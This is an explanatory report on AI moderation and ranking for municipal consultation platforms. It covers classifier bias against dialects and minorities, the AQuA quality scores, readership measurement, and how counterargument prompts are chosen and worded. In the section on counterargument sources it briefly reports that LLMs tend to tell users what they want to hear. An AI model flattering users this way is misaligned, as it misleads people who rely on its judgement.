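An average error rate can hide a high error rate for a small group. In the invented example of 10,000 comments, the classifier wrongly flagged 485 of 9,700 acceptable comments, or 5%. Suppose Turkish speakers wrote 700 of the acceptable comments and the classifier flagged 105 of those. Their false positive rate would be 15%, compared with 4.2% for everyone else.

Researchers have known about such gaps for years. Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026) summarise the early studies in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*. In 2018, Dixon and colleagues showed that a classifier can learn to treat the name of a group as a sign of toxicity if it appears mostly in abusive training examples. In 2019, Sap and colleagues found that classifiers were up to twice as likely to label tweets in African American English as offensive, and Davidson and colleagues found a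 similar bias in classifiers trained on each of five Twitter datasets. In 2021, Dias Oliva and colleagues reported that a widely used toxicity service rated many prominent drag queens' accounts as more toxic than those of white nationalists, because it scored friendly mock insults as hostile.

The people who label the training examples are part of the problem. They were less likely to call a tweet offensive when Sap's team told them which dialect it was probably written in.

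Commercial moderation services still wrongly flagged acceptable comments in 2024, when Hartmann and colleagues tested five of them with more than five million queries. On a collection of fairly long comments, Perspective wrongly flagged 3.3% of the acceptable ones, Amazon's service 7.5% and Google's general text service 58.4%. On a collection of short posts, each of the five wrongly flagged more than 40% of the acceptable ones. A city therefore can't rely on an error rate that a supplier measured on other texts.

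Hartmann and colleagues also changed only the word for a group in otherwise identical sentences. For most minority groups, the sentences received higher hate scores than those about the majority group. The effect was most consistent for LGBTQIA+ people and weak or absent for Asian and Latin American people. In another test, Google's service classified 385 of 400 statements about Jewish people as hateful, although only half were. These errors depend on whom a comment mentions, whereas dialect errors depend on how its author writes. A gay resident who writes that he feels safer on a busy street could get a higher score for mentioning that he is gay.

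### Tests of LLM moderators

LLMs can still judge dialect more harshly than standard English, even though they have learned from far more text than the older classifiers. Törnberg (2026), in *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, tested 19 LLMs from nine organisations. One experiment used 20 pairs of messages with the same content, one in standard American English and the other in African American English. On average, the models called the African American English version toxic 9 percentage points more often and angry 15 points more often. Eighteen models called it toxic more often, and all 19 called it angry more often.

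Törnberg used only twenty pairs and wrote the dialect versions by applying a list of grammatical features. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) cites evidence that such artificial dialect understates the effect of real dialect. The results also come from the United States, and a German city might not find the same gap for Bavarian or for the German of Turkish immigrants. But the similar results across so many models suggest that changing suppliers may not remove the gap.

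Törnberg also varied the names in short biographies. Eighteen of the 19 models rated people with typically Black names as more aggressive, though only by about one percentage point on average. A platform can avoid this risk by removing authors' names before it sends their comments to a model.

Reclaimed slurs, insults that members of the targeted group use among themselves with pride or affection, are a harder test. In *Policy Over Purpose*, Chance and Chang (2026) gave 300 posts containing such words to four general LLMs and four systems built for moderation, and compared their answers with those of people from the communities concerned. Agreement ranged from −0.10 to 0.30, where 0 is the level expected by chance. For the word reclaimed in Black communities, nearly every system scored below zero, and the best reached 0.04. One system, WildGuard, flagged every post that used a slur in a reclaimed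 sense. Its developers designed it to screen requests to chatbots, so it was a poor choice for posts, but a platform could make the same mistake.

Explaining reclaimed language in the model's instructions did not reliably fix such errors, as it raised the accuracy of some systems and lowered that of others. ShieldGemma, Google's moderation model, improved most, but mainly because it became more lenient towards all the posts, including the hateful ones, so it would have let more real abuse through.

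People don't agree on these posts either. The 300 posts come from *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (Chance, Pattichis and colleagues, 2026), an earlier study in which 21 members of the three communities judged them. Agreement within each community was only 0.06 to 0.21 on a similar scale. A city therefore shouldn't assume that one or two Turkish-speaking residents can speak for their community.

Comparisons between languages also need to count missed abuse, not just false positives. Sabadin and colleagues tested five open systems in eleven languages and found that the language a system was worst at interpreting could look the most fairly treated on false positives. A program that can't interpret Kurmanji, for example, may flag nothing in it, which gives a false positive rate of 0% but leaves Kurmanji speakers with no protection from abuse. Two of the three researchers work for a company that sells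 safety software, but that doesn't undermine the reasoning. *Silencing Empowerment, Allowing Bigotry* (2025) found both missed abuse and false positives on the live-streaming site Twitch, where the automatic filter caught only 22% of hateful messages at its strictest setting and also blocked messages that supported the targeted groups.

Most of this evidence comes from social media or from test collections. The closest evidence on participation platforms is a 2025 study by Zangl, cited in *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026). The study found that toxicity tools on civic platforms handled content about minorities inconsistently and often gave no clear explanation.

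### Political views

*Mapping Election Toxicity on Social Media across Issue, Ideology, and Psychosocial Dimensions* (2026) reports toxic labels on 18.9% of left-leaning posts and 21.4% of right-leaning posts, but only 4.0% of neutral posts. The small gap between left and right could reflect classifier bias or slightly more abuse from one side. To find out, people from both sides would have to label the same posts without seeing the classifier's scores.

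Moderation can change the balance of a debate even if every decision is correct. *The Content Moderator's Dilemma* (Habibi, Hovy and Schwarz, 2024) simulated the removal of toxic posts from 5 million American political tweets. Removing tweets that scored above 0.8 for toxicity changed the content about as much as deleting 4 of 67 topics. Removing tweets at random had no such effect. People discuss some subjects more angrily than others, so a toxicity filter removes more posts about those subjects.

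Suppose, with invented numbers, that 200 residents comment on each side of the street plan. Shopkeepers who fear bankruptcy break the rules in 10% of the comments against the closure, and supporters in 2% of theirs. After moderators remove every offending comment, 180 opponents and 196 supporters remain. The planning department would underestimate the opposition even though nobody had made a mistake. This is a good reason to invite commenters to rephrase their comments, and to count each removed comment's position on the plan separately from its wording.

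An LLM's instructions can also make it favour one side. In *Ideology-Based LLMs for Content Moderation*, Civelli, Bernardelle and colleagues (2025) told models to judge content as people with strong political views would. Overall accuracy hardly changed, but models with different personas flagged content at different rates and tended to protect their own side. A city is unlikely to give its moderator a political persona, but it should still test comments for and against its plan separately, because a bias that barely affects overall accuracy is easy to miss.

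### How AQuA scores a comment

Instead of sorting comments by popularity or date, a platform can rank them by deliberative quality, meaning how far they give reasons, show respect and respond to others. Behrendt, Wagner and colleagues (2024), in *AQuA*, introduced a score for this purpose. It combines 20 indicators, including whether a comment justifies its position, proposes a solution, refers to other users, tells a personal story or uses sarcasm. A small model predicts the value of each indicator, and the score is the weighted sum

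score = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + w₂₀f₂₀

where f is the predicted value of an indicator and w is its weight. The result is then scaled to lie between 0 and 5. The models learned from experts' ratings, while the weights come from how non-experts judged the quality of comments. A positive weight raises the score and a negative one, as for incivility, lowers it.

Behrendt, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *Supporting Online Discussions*, built the score into adhocracy+. The platform displays up to three of the highest-scoring comments at the top, in light green, if they exceed a threshold. The rest follow in chronological order. This is milder than ranking the whole list, but in a debate with 300 comments, at least 297 still don't appear in the top places.

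The following example uses only five indicators, and its comments, weights and predicted values are invented. Two residents make a similar point. Leyla writes, "Mr Krause drives in at six, before the first bus, and has had his coffee with me every morning since his wife died. Where will he park?" Another shopkeeper writes, "The city should allow cars until nine, because early customers from the villages have no bus."

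| Indicator | Weight | Leyla's story | Formal argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| Justification | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| Solution proposal | 0.4 | 0 | 1 |
| Additional knowledge | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Storytelling | 0.1 | 1 | 0 |
| Sarcasm | −0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| Weighted sum | | 0.27 | 0.75 |
| Score from 0 to 5 | | 2.0 | 4.0 |

With these weights, the sum can range from −0.2 to 1, so the scaled score is 5 × (sum + 0.2) ÷ 1.2. The formal argument scores higher mainly because it proposes a solution, which is useful to the planning department. Leyla's comment, unlike the formal argument, describes what the closure would do to a particular person, but storytelling has a low weight. If the city raised that weight to 0.4 and rescaled the scores, Leyla's comment would get 2.6 and the other shopkeeper's 3.2. The city is therefore deciding what it values when it chooses the weights, even though they look like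 a technical setting.

Prediction errors also affect scores. If the software mistook "Where will he park?" for sarcasm and gave that indicator a value of 0.8, Leyla's original score would fall from 2.0 to 1.3. Such a mistake is quite likely. The F1 score combines precision with the share of real cases that a classifier finds, and a perfect score is 1. *Supporting Online Discussions* reports an F1 of 0.48 for sarcasm and 0.37 for relevance, compared with 0.69 for justification, 0.85 for storytelling and 0.97 for polite forms of address.

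Even the high figures can mislead, because they are averages weighted by how common each answer is. If, hypothetically, 97% of comments contained no polite form of address, a program that always answered "no" would have a weighted F1 of about 0.96 without finding any of the comments that did. An organiser should ask how many of the real cases the model finds.

*The Deliberative Deficit* (2026) used AQuA to score 1,320 discussions held entirely between LLMs. They averaged 2.94, almost the same as the 2.98 for people at Europolis, the multilingual face-to-face event. The LLMs had nothing at stake, so the total score appears to measure the form of good discussion more than anyone's stake in it. Residents who have a chatbot write in that form could move up the ranking past those who write for themselves.

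Other methods would produce different rankings. *Can we use automated approaches to measure the quality of online political discussion?* (Kroon and Trilling, 2025) compared more than 50 automatic measures on 3,862 hand-coded comments, and the results varied strongly between types of method. AQuA's scores are easier to check than a single mark from an LLM because an organiser can look up which indicators raised or lowered them.

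### The dispute over civility and formal argument

Critics object to ranking people by civility and formal reasoning because schools and offices teach both. Someone who writes reports for a living knows how to sound calm and put the proposal first. Leyla may know more about the street but share what she knows as a story, and her anger may be a reasonable response to a plan that threatens her business. On this view, a quality score gives the top places to people who already have influence and makes their advantage look like merit.

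A large German study gives this objection some support. In *Can AI Gauge Deliberative Quality?*, Puschmann and three co-authors (2026) compared several openly available LLMs and used the most suitable one to analyse 64,223 German-language comments about climate change on X. They measured emotion and storytelling as well as rationality and civility. Public speakers were mostly civil, rational and constructive. Other users replied to each other more, joked more, expressed more negative emotion and were uncivil more often. A ranking based on rationality and civility would therefore tend to favour public speakers, while one that also counted replies would treat other users better.

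Scholars call the wider set of standards "type II" deliberation. *Storytelling (Online Discussions/Discussion Quality)* includes personal experiences and narratives from participants' lives and surroundings in this category. According to *What makes discussions constructive?*, a thesis on argument and deliberative quality, telling stories can help people see another's perspective and causes less conflict than arguing about values.

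Defenders of shared standards answer that weaker speakers need them most. *AI and Deliberation* describes civility as letting people speak without fear of personal attack. A confident man with many friends on the platform can get by without rules more easily than a newcomer. *Whose Judgments Count?* (2026) also supports this view. It asked people to judge identical comments, and women, Asian, Black and LGB participants were generally more likely to ask for removal. Some differences were small, with predicted probabilities of 0.33 for LGB participants and 0.31 for others, but they are enough to reject the assumption that minorities as a whole want less moderation.

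The two sides disagree less than it seems, because removal and ranking call for different standards. A rule against attacking people protects weaker speakers and takes no special education to follow, so it is a fair condition for publication. Once a comment meets that condition, the platform has little justification for ranking it higher because it is especially polite. Officials do need commenters' reasons to make decisions, but a platform can ask for them ("What makes you think so?") instead of ranking comments lower when people don't give reasons unprompted.

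Adding storytelling and emotion to a score also has risks. A moving story about one customer can outweigh sound figures about a thousand. The software may misread emotion more often in some groups than in others. *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger* (2025) found that two GPT-based systems missed joy in African American English about four times as often as in general American English. Organisers who want stories to count may do better to give them their own section, as Mikhaylovskaya and Roumeas suggest, than to score how moving they are.

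### Measuring exposure by group

To judge whether its platform treats people fairly, a city needs to know how many people saw each comment as well as which comments were removed. The platform can count each person once per comment, after the comment has been on their screen for, say, two seconds. The city then compares readership across groups that matter in the debate, such as comments with different original languages or different positions on the plan. It should include comments that moderators wrongly removed, with the readers they had before removal, because leaving them out would hide the effect of removal.

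In this invented example, 300 acceptable comments have 12,000 readers in total, counting each person once for every comment they see. Moderators removed the rejected comments before any readers saw them.

| | German | Turkish |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable comments | 270 | 30 |
| Published | 262 (97%) | 27 (90%) |
| Total readers | 11,400 | 600 |
| Readers per published comment | 43.5 | 22.2 |
| Readers per acceptable comment | 42.2 | 20.0 |

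Turkish comments make up 10% of the acceptable comments but receive 5% of the readers. An acceptable Turkish comment has 0.47 times as many readers as a German one. This ratio is the product of two others:

0.47 = (90% ÷ 97%) × (22.2 ÷ 43.5) = 0.93 × 0.51

The first factor reflects wrongful removal and lowers the relative exposure of Turkish comments by about 7%. The second covers everything that happens after publication and lowers it by about half, so the city would have missed most of the problem if it had checked only removals.

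The second factor can have several causes. Turkish comments may have waited longer in the queue, appeared later in the consultation, ranked lower, or been left out of the highlights. The city should record each comment's waiting time and position, and compare comments from the same days. To measure how much the ranking contributes, the city can show a randomly chosen half of visitors the comments in random order. If the gap disappears for them, the ranking caused it.

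A few popular comments can distort an average, so the city should look at the median as well. With only 30 Turkish comments, chance may explain part of the gap. A computer can test this by shuffling the labels "German" and "Turkish" among the 300 comments 1,000 times and counting how often a gap this large appears. If that happens in only 10 shuffles, chance is an unlikely explanation.

The more groups the city compares, the larger the gap that chance alone can produce between the highest and lowest results. Sabadin and colleagues warn that the measured difference between the best-served and worst-served groups is too large even when a system serves all groups equally. For example, suppose a classifier wrongly flags 5% of acceptable comments in each of six groups, and the city tests 100 acceptable comments from each. The highest and lowest measured false positive rates will still differ by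 about 5.5 percentage points on average. If a group looks badly treated, the city should run a second test on that group before acting.

### Remedies and their costs

To remedy unequal moderation errors, the city can check the threshold separately for each group. It can do this with test comments, so it doesn't have to ask residents about their ethnicity or sexuality. Adapting the method of Hartmann and colleagues, it can write pairs of comments that differ only in dialect or in one detail, such as "as a Turkish shopkeeper" and "as a German shopkeeper". A consistent difference in scores reveals a bias before anyone posts.

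It is usually better to keep one threshold for all languages and have a bilingual moderator check the Turkish flags first. This takes staff time, but it corrects errors without weakening protection against abuse. Raising the threshold for Turkish comments would let more abuse through, and Turkish-speaking residents may be its main targets. Sabadin and colleagues make the same point about dialects. Unequal thresholds are also hard to explain to someone whose comment the platform held while it published a similar one in another language.

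Habibi and colleagues suggest using an LLM to rephrase toxic posts instead of removing them, and found that this preserved more of the content. But rephrasing changes people's words and could also erase dialect, in which case residents would have to give up their own way of speaking to be seen. All six models in *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* were more likely to continue in standard English, even after text in dialect.

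Random order is the simplest remedy for unequal ranking. Each visitor sees the comments in a different order, so every comment has the same chance of being at the top. The platform should keep replies attached to the comments they answer and keep the order fixed during a visit, so that people can find comments again. The drawbacks are that people see more repetition and more weak comments, and two neighbours who discuss the debate may have read different parts of it. These drawbacks may be smaller than they sound, since participants in the adhocracy+ trial were no more satisfied with AI-selected top comments than with randomly selected ones. A platform can also rotate the order, for example by moving a different tenth of the comments to the top each day, which is easier for staff to check.

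A guaranteed minimum goes further by showing each new comment near the top until a set number of people have seen it. The city has to check that it has enough readers for this. A minimum of 40 readers for each of 300 comments requires 12,000 views, so 600 visitors would have to see 20 comments each. If most of them read only five, the city can promise ten readers at most, and only if it uses no other ranking. A guarantee for every comment also rewards people who post often, and an organised campaign could use up the available views. Limiting the guarantee to one comment per person avoids this if people can't easily open several accounts.

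The last remedy is to tell authors what has happened to their comments. Leyla should be able to see whether her comment is waiting for review, how many people have seen it, and whether it was eligible for the highlights. If it received a quality score, she should also see which indicators lowered the score and be able to report a mistake, such as a sincere remark marked as sarcastic. Some people will use this information to tailor their comments to the score, and others may be discouraged if few people have seen theirs. The platform can reduce both effects by ranking less and by showing the number of readers beside something the author can do, such as ask for a place in the next day's rotation.

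## Choosing, wording and timing a counterargument prompt

A counterargument prompt can bring readers to a comment far down the page. Leyla's comment may rank 280th, but Jonas will read it if the platform shows it to him with a question. The organiser has to decide where the counterarguments come from, how the software chooses one for each person, what the message says and when it appears.

### Where the counterargument comes from

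Another participant's comment is the most authentic source of a counterargument. Leyla means what she wrote, knows the street, and can answer if Jonas replies. But participants also repeat rumours, and the platform can only show arguments somebody has posted. If no delivery driver takes part, Jonas may never read a driver's objection.

A vetted briefing can fill such gaps. On the Stanford platform, organisers prepare arguments for and against each proposal before the event, so they can include the drivers' problem and check the facts. But they also choose which arguments to include. A city that wants to close the street could pair its best argument with a weak objection without stating anything false, so people from both sides should approve the list. Gelauff and colleagues also see potential for generative AI to draft agendas for experts to vet. That would save time, but experts who correct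 a draft may not notice what it leaves out.

Scientific literature is a third possible source. According to Behrendt and colleagues, BCause, a discussion platform from Britain's Open University, suggests arguments from scientific publications based on the user's stance. Research from other cities could tell Jonas whether shops usually lose trade when cars are removed, but not how Leyla's customers travel. He also can't question a study as he could a neighbour. The feature may no longer be central to BCause, since De Liddo, Anastasiou and Buckingham Shum (2026), in *Human/AI Collective Intelligence for Deliberative Democracy*, list its key features as transcript import, argument networks and maps of themes.

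Transcript import gives the organiser a less obvious kind of power. *BCause* (Anastasiou and De Liddo, 2025) describes how the software turns a recorded meeting into positions with arguments for and against them, which moderators can correct. Moderators choose how many positions to extract per issue (3 to 10) and how many arguments per position (1 to 4). They can also tilt the selection towards supporting or opposing arguments. If city staff tilted it towards support, many objections from a residents' meeting would be missing before the software chose any prompts. A public body that uses such a tool should publish its settings.

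An LLM can write a counterargument to almost any position, in many languages, even when nobody on the platform disagrees with the user. But nobody holds the view it argues for, and it may invent a fact about the street. Whoever writes the LLM's instructions influences every counterargument prompt. LLMs also tend to tell users what they want to hear. Enríquez and colleagues cite experiments in which people saw a chatbot that agreed with them as unbiased and one that disagreed as biased, although both were equally biased. Some users may therefore dismiss even a fair counterargument if they know an LLM wrote it. The LLM's power to persuade users is a separate concern.

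| Source | Authenticity | Accuracy | Coverage | Organiser's power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participant's comment | High, and the author can reply | Unchecked | Only what people have posted | Limited to the selection rules |
| Vetted briefing | Lower, unless it quotes people | Good if both sides check it | As wide as the organisers make it | High, through the choice of arguments |
| Scientific literature | Low | Good on general facts, uncertain for one street | Weak on local effects and values | Moderate, through the choice of publications |
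| LLM | None | Variable | Almost any position | High, and shared with the supplier |

For the German city, the best default is to use participants' comments as counterarguments, and to use vetted arguments for objections that no participant has raised. Each prompt should name its source, because Jonas may reasonably treat a neighbour's experience differently from a paragraph written by city staff.

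### Prompts that only ask a question

A platform can also make people think without supplying an argument. Enríquez and colleagues describe a "Socratic" dialogue in which an LLM asks users to give the arguments for their position but adds no information of its own.

*BCause* (Anastasiou and De Liddo, 2023) describes a simpler version. Users who want to argue for or against a position must first move a slider between "strongly disagree" and "strongly agree". The platform then shows them how the whole group answered. A separate "reflection card" asks whether the information is trustworthy, whether the position is polarised, whether it deserves priority, and how far the user expects the group to agree with it. In a test with 216 people, participants' ratings of their engagement and understanding did not differ significantly between versions with and without these features. The same research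 group's DemocraticReflection, a tool for audiences at live events, adds AI-generated questions.

A question needs no stance detection, and it contains a false claim about the street only if its author puts one in. But people can't come up with an objection they have never heard. Asked "What might someone on the other side say?", Jonas may mention parking but not think of the early customers from villages without a bus. A question therefore works better alongside a comment than in place of one. A question can also argue for one side, as in "Have you thought about the families who will lose their income?"

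### How adhocracy+ chooses a comment

Behrendt and colleagues built a module for adhocracy+ that recommends comments from the other side. For Jonas, it would work like this:

1. When he first logs in, the platform asks whether he is in favour of the closure or against it, and stores his answer. A stored political opinion brings legal duties with it.
2. Whenever someone posts a comment, a classifier labels it "in favour" or "against" by comparing it with the debate question. It has no neutral category.
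3. The platform gathers the comments labelled "against" and draws one at random. If there are none, it tells Jonas that it can't suggest a comment at the moment.
4. A pop-up displays the comment, mentions that it is already part of the discussion, and asks, "Do you want to reply to it?"
5. Once he has replied, the pop-up closes and the page scrolls to the comment in the discussion. He can click an icon to get another opposing comment, if there is one.

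The classifier is a German version of BERT, a language model much smaller than today's LLMs. The developers trained it on X-Stance, a collection that includes 48,600 German comments by Swiss candidates for office on 150 political questions. Those questions are unlikely to cover a local proposal about a street in a German city, so the developers have an LLM write artificial comments for and against the proposal and train the classifier on them as well. *The Power of LLM-Generated Synthetic Data for Stance Detection* (2024) reports that 1,000 artificial comments worked almost as well as real comments labelled by people. The artificial comments also help to identify the real comments that are hardest for the classifier, which people can then label by hand. Participants never see the artificial comments, so the LLM's arguments don't enter the debate.

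A city could avoid using a classifier by asking commenters to mark their comments as for, against or neither. Barcelona's Decidim platform displayed these marks on comments. Aragón, Kaltenbrunner and colleagues (2017), in *Deliberative Platform Design*, found that comments marked as negative were more likely to draw people into discussion. Some commenters will skip the question or click the wrong answer, but people know their own views better than a classifier does.

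### How often the comment really disagrees

The classifier was about 74% accurate on the X-Stance test comments. Suppose 60 of 100 comments favour the closure and 40 oppose it, and the classifier makes errors equally often on both sides.

Jonas supports the closure, so the platform draws his prompt from the comments labelled "against". These include 74% of the 40 opposing comments (29.6) and 26% of the 60 supporting ones (15.6), or 45.2 in total. His prompt will therefore oppose his view about 65% of the time (29.6 out of 45.2), and about one prompt in three will show him someone who agrees with him. Without the classifier, a comment drawn at random from the whole debate would oppose him only 40% of the time.

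In general, the chance that the prompt is truly opposing is

a × m / (a × m + (1 − a) × (1 − m))

where a is the classifier's accuracy and m is the share of comments that oppose the user's view. For Leyla, who is against the closure, m is 60% and the chance is 81%. If only 10 of the 100 comments opposed the closure, the chance for a supporter would fall to 24%. The module is therefore least reliable for people in a large majority, who are also the least likely to come across the other side by themselves.

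A classifier may make more errors on one side than the other. *Finding Common Ground* (2025) tested six LLMs on whether statements were for or against a claim, and found that they labelled some positive statements as negative. If a classifier recognises 85% of the opposing comments but only 65% of the supporting ones, its overall accuracy in the example is 73%, almost the same as before. But a prompt now shows supporters a real opposing comment only 62% of the time, while it shows opponents a real supporting comment 87% of the time. The city should measure errors separately for each side.

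Comments that take no side cause further errors, because a classifier with two categories must label them as supporting or opposing. With 50 supporting comments, 30 opposing ones and 20 that are neither, a prompt meant to show a supporter an opposing comment would do so only 49% of the time if the classifier split the 20 evenly.

The city can improve on these figures by checking the 45 or so comments labelled "against" by hand, which would take less than an hour at one minute each. The platform could also display several comments and let Jonas choose which to answer. In the original example, at least one of two randomly drawn comments would oppose him about 88% of the time, and at least one of three about 96%. Enríquez and colleagues recommend offering several options because a single recommendation can anchor people's thinking.

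### What newer models achieve

Li, Ning and colleagues (2026), in *Can Decision Models Understand Stance?*, tested how well recent models label text as in favour, against or neutral. GPT-5.6 correctly labelled 78.5% of separate English texts and 74.7% of messages in Chinese conversations. Claude Sonnet 5 scored 74.8% and 72.5%. Both models ran with reasoning mode off, so they might do better with it on.

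These figures range from slightly below the adhocracy+ classifier's 74% to more than four points above it. They aren't directly comparable, because choosing among three categories is harder than choosing between two, and the texts and languages differ. In 2,584 conversational messages, GPT-5.6 confused "in favour" with "against" only 35 times, and all its other errors involved the neutral category. Those errors are much less harmful in a counterargument prompt, because Jonas would sometimes get a comment that takes no side but hardly ever one from his own side.

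Large models outperform smaller ones most clearly on replies. The stance of a comment such as "No, they won't" depends on what it answers. A smaller model that Li and colleagues trained for the task got 79.3% of the standalone English texts right, slightly more than GPT-5.6, but only 61.0% of the conversational messages. The adhocracy+ classifier receives only the debate question and the comment, not the earlier messages, so it probably struggles with short replies too. The simplest precaution is to choose prompts only from comments that make sense by themselves, which are also easier for the recipient to answer.

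Classifying comments costs little. Li and colleagues paid $3.90 to have GPT-5.6 classify 3,006 English texts, so 300 comments of similar length would cost about 40 cents. A city would still have to test the model on its own residents' comments, because irony, dialect and faulty translation can all make a comment appear to take the opposite stance.

### The Stanford speaking nudges

In a live discussion, the software has seconds to choose a prompt, and interrupting the speaker would be rude. The Stanford platform avoids both problems by using arguments that organisers have already vetted and by waiting for silence. Its speaking nudges mainly invite people to talk, but some also present a neglected argument.

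The platform nudges everyone in the room when nobody has spoken for 20 seconds. It nudges an individual who has not spoken for a set time, typically 180 seconds. An administrator can also nudge someone by hand, unless that person has received a nudge very recently. The message appears on the participant's screen and draws attention to the button for requesting a turn.

The software picks the wording at random from up to 20 prepared texts in the room's language. Some are general, such as "What are your thoughts on the proposal being discussed?" Others include the participant's name. Since May 2022, some have quoted the vetted argument that the group has discussed least, with the question "What do you think about this argument?" The software finds this argument by analysing the live transcript to track which arguments have come up.

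A group may have neglected an argument because it is weak, and an objection the organisers left out of the briefing will never appear in a nudge.

The platform also skips some nudges at random, so researchers can compare what participants do after a nudge with what they do when one was due but not shown. Suppose participants ask to speak within a minute after 27% of 900 displayed nudges and 15% of 100 skipped ones (invented figures). The nudge then raises the rate by 12 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 8. The same comparison can reveal a technical fault. During the year when the platform recorded nudges as shown but did not display them, the two rates should have been equal apart from chance, and an organiser who compared them after every event would have had an early warning.

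### Wording

The adhocracy+ pop-up sensibly doesn't describe the comment as an opposing view, because a third of the picks may be wrong. If Jonas reads "Here is someone who disagrees with you" above a comment that agrees with him, he will stop trusting the prompts. With neutral wording, the same mistake only wastes a little of his time. Once staff have checked the comments, the platform can describe them as opposing views.

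The prompt "Do you want to reply to it?" may just invite a rebuttal. If the city wants open-mindedness more than activity, it could ask Jonas, "What in this comment should the city take into account?" He can answer this without changing his mind. "Why might you be wrong?" takes about as much effort to answer but sounds like an accusation.

The prompt should quote the comment in full or link to it, because a short excerpt can reduce a careful objection to a slogan. It should also use the same wording for both sides. If supporters read "Some residents are concerned" and opponents read "Experts point out", the city is campaigning for the proposal. Stanford's practice of choosing randomly among prepared texts is worth copying, because it shows which wording works and keeps people from tiring of one sentence.

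### Timing, frequency and dismissal

adhocracy+ asks for a stance at the first login, when people may have read nothing yet. This lets the prompts start early, but someone who has just declared a side may feel bound to defend it. The city could add "I don't know yet" as an answer and show those users one comment from each side. It should also let people change their answer, or the platform will go on challenging a view they have given up.

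Prompting Jonas before he writes lets him take Leyla's point into account in his comment, but it also delays what he came to say, and he may close the prompt. It is usually better to prompt him right after he posts, because he has had his say and is still thinking about the subject. Enríquez and colleagues cite research by Chen and others in which people felt better represented, and found the process fairer, when comments progressed from views similar to their own to different ones. Jonas's first prompt could therefore show a comment from someone who supports the closure but wants cars to have access until nine, and he could see Leyla's comment on his next visit.

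Platforms should also wait to show prompts until there are enough opposing comments to choose from. If prompts begin when only three exist, those three will collect most of the replies. Even if comments are picked at random, those posted early have more chances to be picked. Platforms can correct this by choosing from the comments that have appeared in the fewest prompts.

The number of prompts affects authors as well as readers. Suppose 270 supporters and 30 opponents have each written one comment, and each person receives one prompt from the other side. With perfect classification, each opposing comment goes to an average of nine people, while only about one in nine supporting comments appears in a prompt. This gives the minority valuable visibility. But if a third of recipients reply, each opponent gets three replies on average, or nine if each person receives three prompts. Leyla, who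 runs a bakery, may not have time to answer that many. The platform could stop using a comment in prompts after, say, five replies, and one prompt per visit is probably enough for readers.

Enríquez and colleagues recommend making AI assistance optional instead of the default. This has a serious drawback for counterargument prompts, because the people who switch them on will mostly be those who already look for other views. A fair compromise is to have prompts on at the start, explain them, and put "Not now" and "Don't show me these again" beside the reply button, at the same size as that button. Closing a prompt should not affect how visible a person's comments are.

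### Questions with more than two sides

Most planning questions have more than two answers. The city might close the street completely, close it after nine in the morning, make it one-way or leave it as it is. A resident who wants the nine o'clock rule disagrees with both Jonas and Leyla, but a classifier with two categories has to group him with one of them.

BCause's structure handles this better because an issue can have several positions, each with its own arguments for and against. The platform could show Jonas an argument against the option he prefers or for a rival one. The Stanford platform lets organisers replace the lists of arguments for and against with general "considerations", such as noise, access and trade. Organisers can then use a prompt to raise a consideration that the user hasn't mentioned, without treating anyone as an opponent.

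Software detects stance less accurately when the options are full statements. In the conversations that Li and colleagues tested, GPT-5.6 scored 78.0 out of 100 for topics named in a phrase and 70.7 for complete claims. For example, "The city should close the street after nine except to residents" has two conditions, and a commenter may accept one and reject the other. Asking commenters to tick the option they are writing about would prevent many of these errors.

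### False balance

False balance means presenting two positions as equally well supported when they aren't. A counterargument prompt can easily create it by putting one comment opposite the user's view without showing how much evidence supports each. If Jonas correctly writes that exhaust fumes damage people's lungs, a platform that picks counterarguments at random might spread a falsehood by showing him another user's claim that the fumes are harmless.

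The Stanford platform doesn't fact-check participants, following guidelines that Stanford's Center for Deliberative Democracy wrote for human moderators, who should neither correct false statements nor add outside information. Instead, it displays vetted arguments at the relevant moment. Prompts drawn from these arguments are safe if the vetting was good. A platform that draws prompts from participants' comments lacks this protection, even if it moderates for abuse, because a false comment can be polite.

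The city can treat questions of fact and questions of policy differently. The prompts need not give both answers to a factual question, such as whether fumes are harmful. But whether cleaner air is worth the loss of some customers is a matter of judgement, so supporters and opponents should both expect a challenge. Before the debate opens, independent experts could list the relevant facts on which the evidence is clear, and staff could leave comments that contradict those facts out of the prompts. The comments would stay in the discussion, where anyone can answer them.

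This gives the organiser power that it could abuse. A city that wants the closure might declare it "settled" that shops gain from pedestrian streets, even though people dispute the effect on this street. The list should therefore be short and public, with a way to challenge each entry, and opponents of the plan should help choose the experts.

Platforms need a stricter rule for counterarguments that question someone's basic rights, and shouldn't use them as prompts. If a wheelchair user writes that she needs to reach the pharmacy by car, the software shouldn't show her a comment saying that disabled people should shop elsewhere and invite her to reply, even if the comment is polite enough to pass moderation. She would have to defend her right to use the street, while most other people only have to defend an opinion about traffic. Prompts can still cover how to provide access, such as through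 permits or reserved parking, because people can disagree about that without questioning anyone's equal standing.

### Signs that a prompt is failing

Most failures leave traces in the platform's records or in what people write back.

| Sign | Likely cause | First remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Many replies say "I agree" | The classifier has misread the comments' stance | Check the comments by hand |
| Most people close the pop-up within a second or two | It appears too early or too often | Show it after posting, once per visit |
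| A few comments appear in most prompts | Too few opposing comments, or an early start | Draw from the least-shown comments and add vetted arguments |
| One side often gets no suggestion | Hardly anyone has posted the opposing view | Use the briefing and invite missing groups |
| Replies are mostly put-downs | The wording invites a rebuttal | Ask what the comment gets right |
| Authors stop answering or complain of pressure | Too many people receive the same comment | Limit the replies that prompts can bring |
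| Displayed and skipped prompts have the same result | The prompt has no effect or never reached the screen | Test it on a participant's device |
| People report false or degrading prompts | Nobody vetted the comments for this use | Pause the prompts and review the comments |

The organiser should look at these signs separately for each side and each language. If 10% of all users switch the prompts off, that may seem acceptable, but not if it is 4% of the closure's supporters and 25% of its opponents (invented figures). A high number of replies doesn't prove success, since an insulting comment can attract more replies than a thoughtful one. The organiser will often learn more from reading 50 prompts with their replies than from the totals.

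## What experiments with counterargument prompts have found

Researchers can spot a broken prompt from a platform's own records, but to show that a prompt works, they have to compare people who receive it with similar people who don't.

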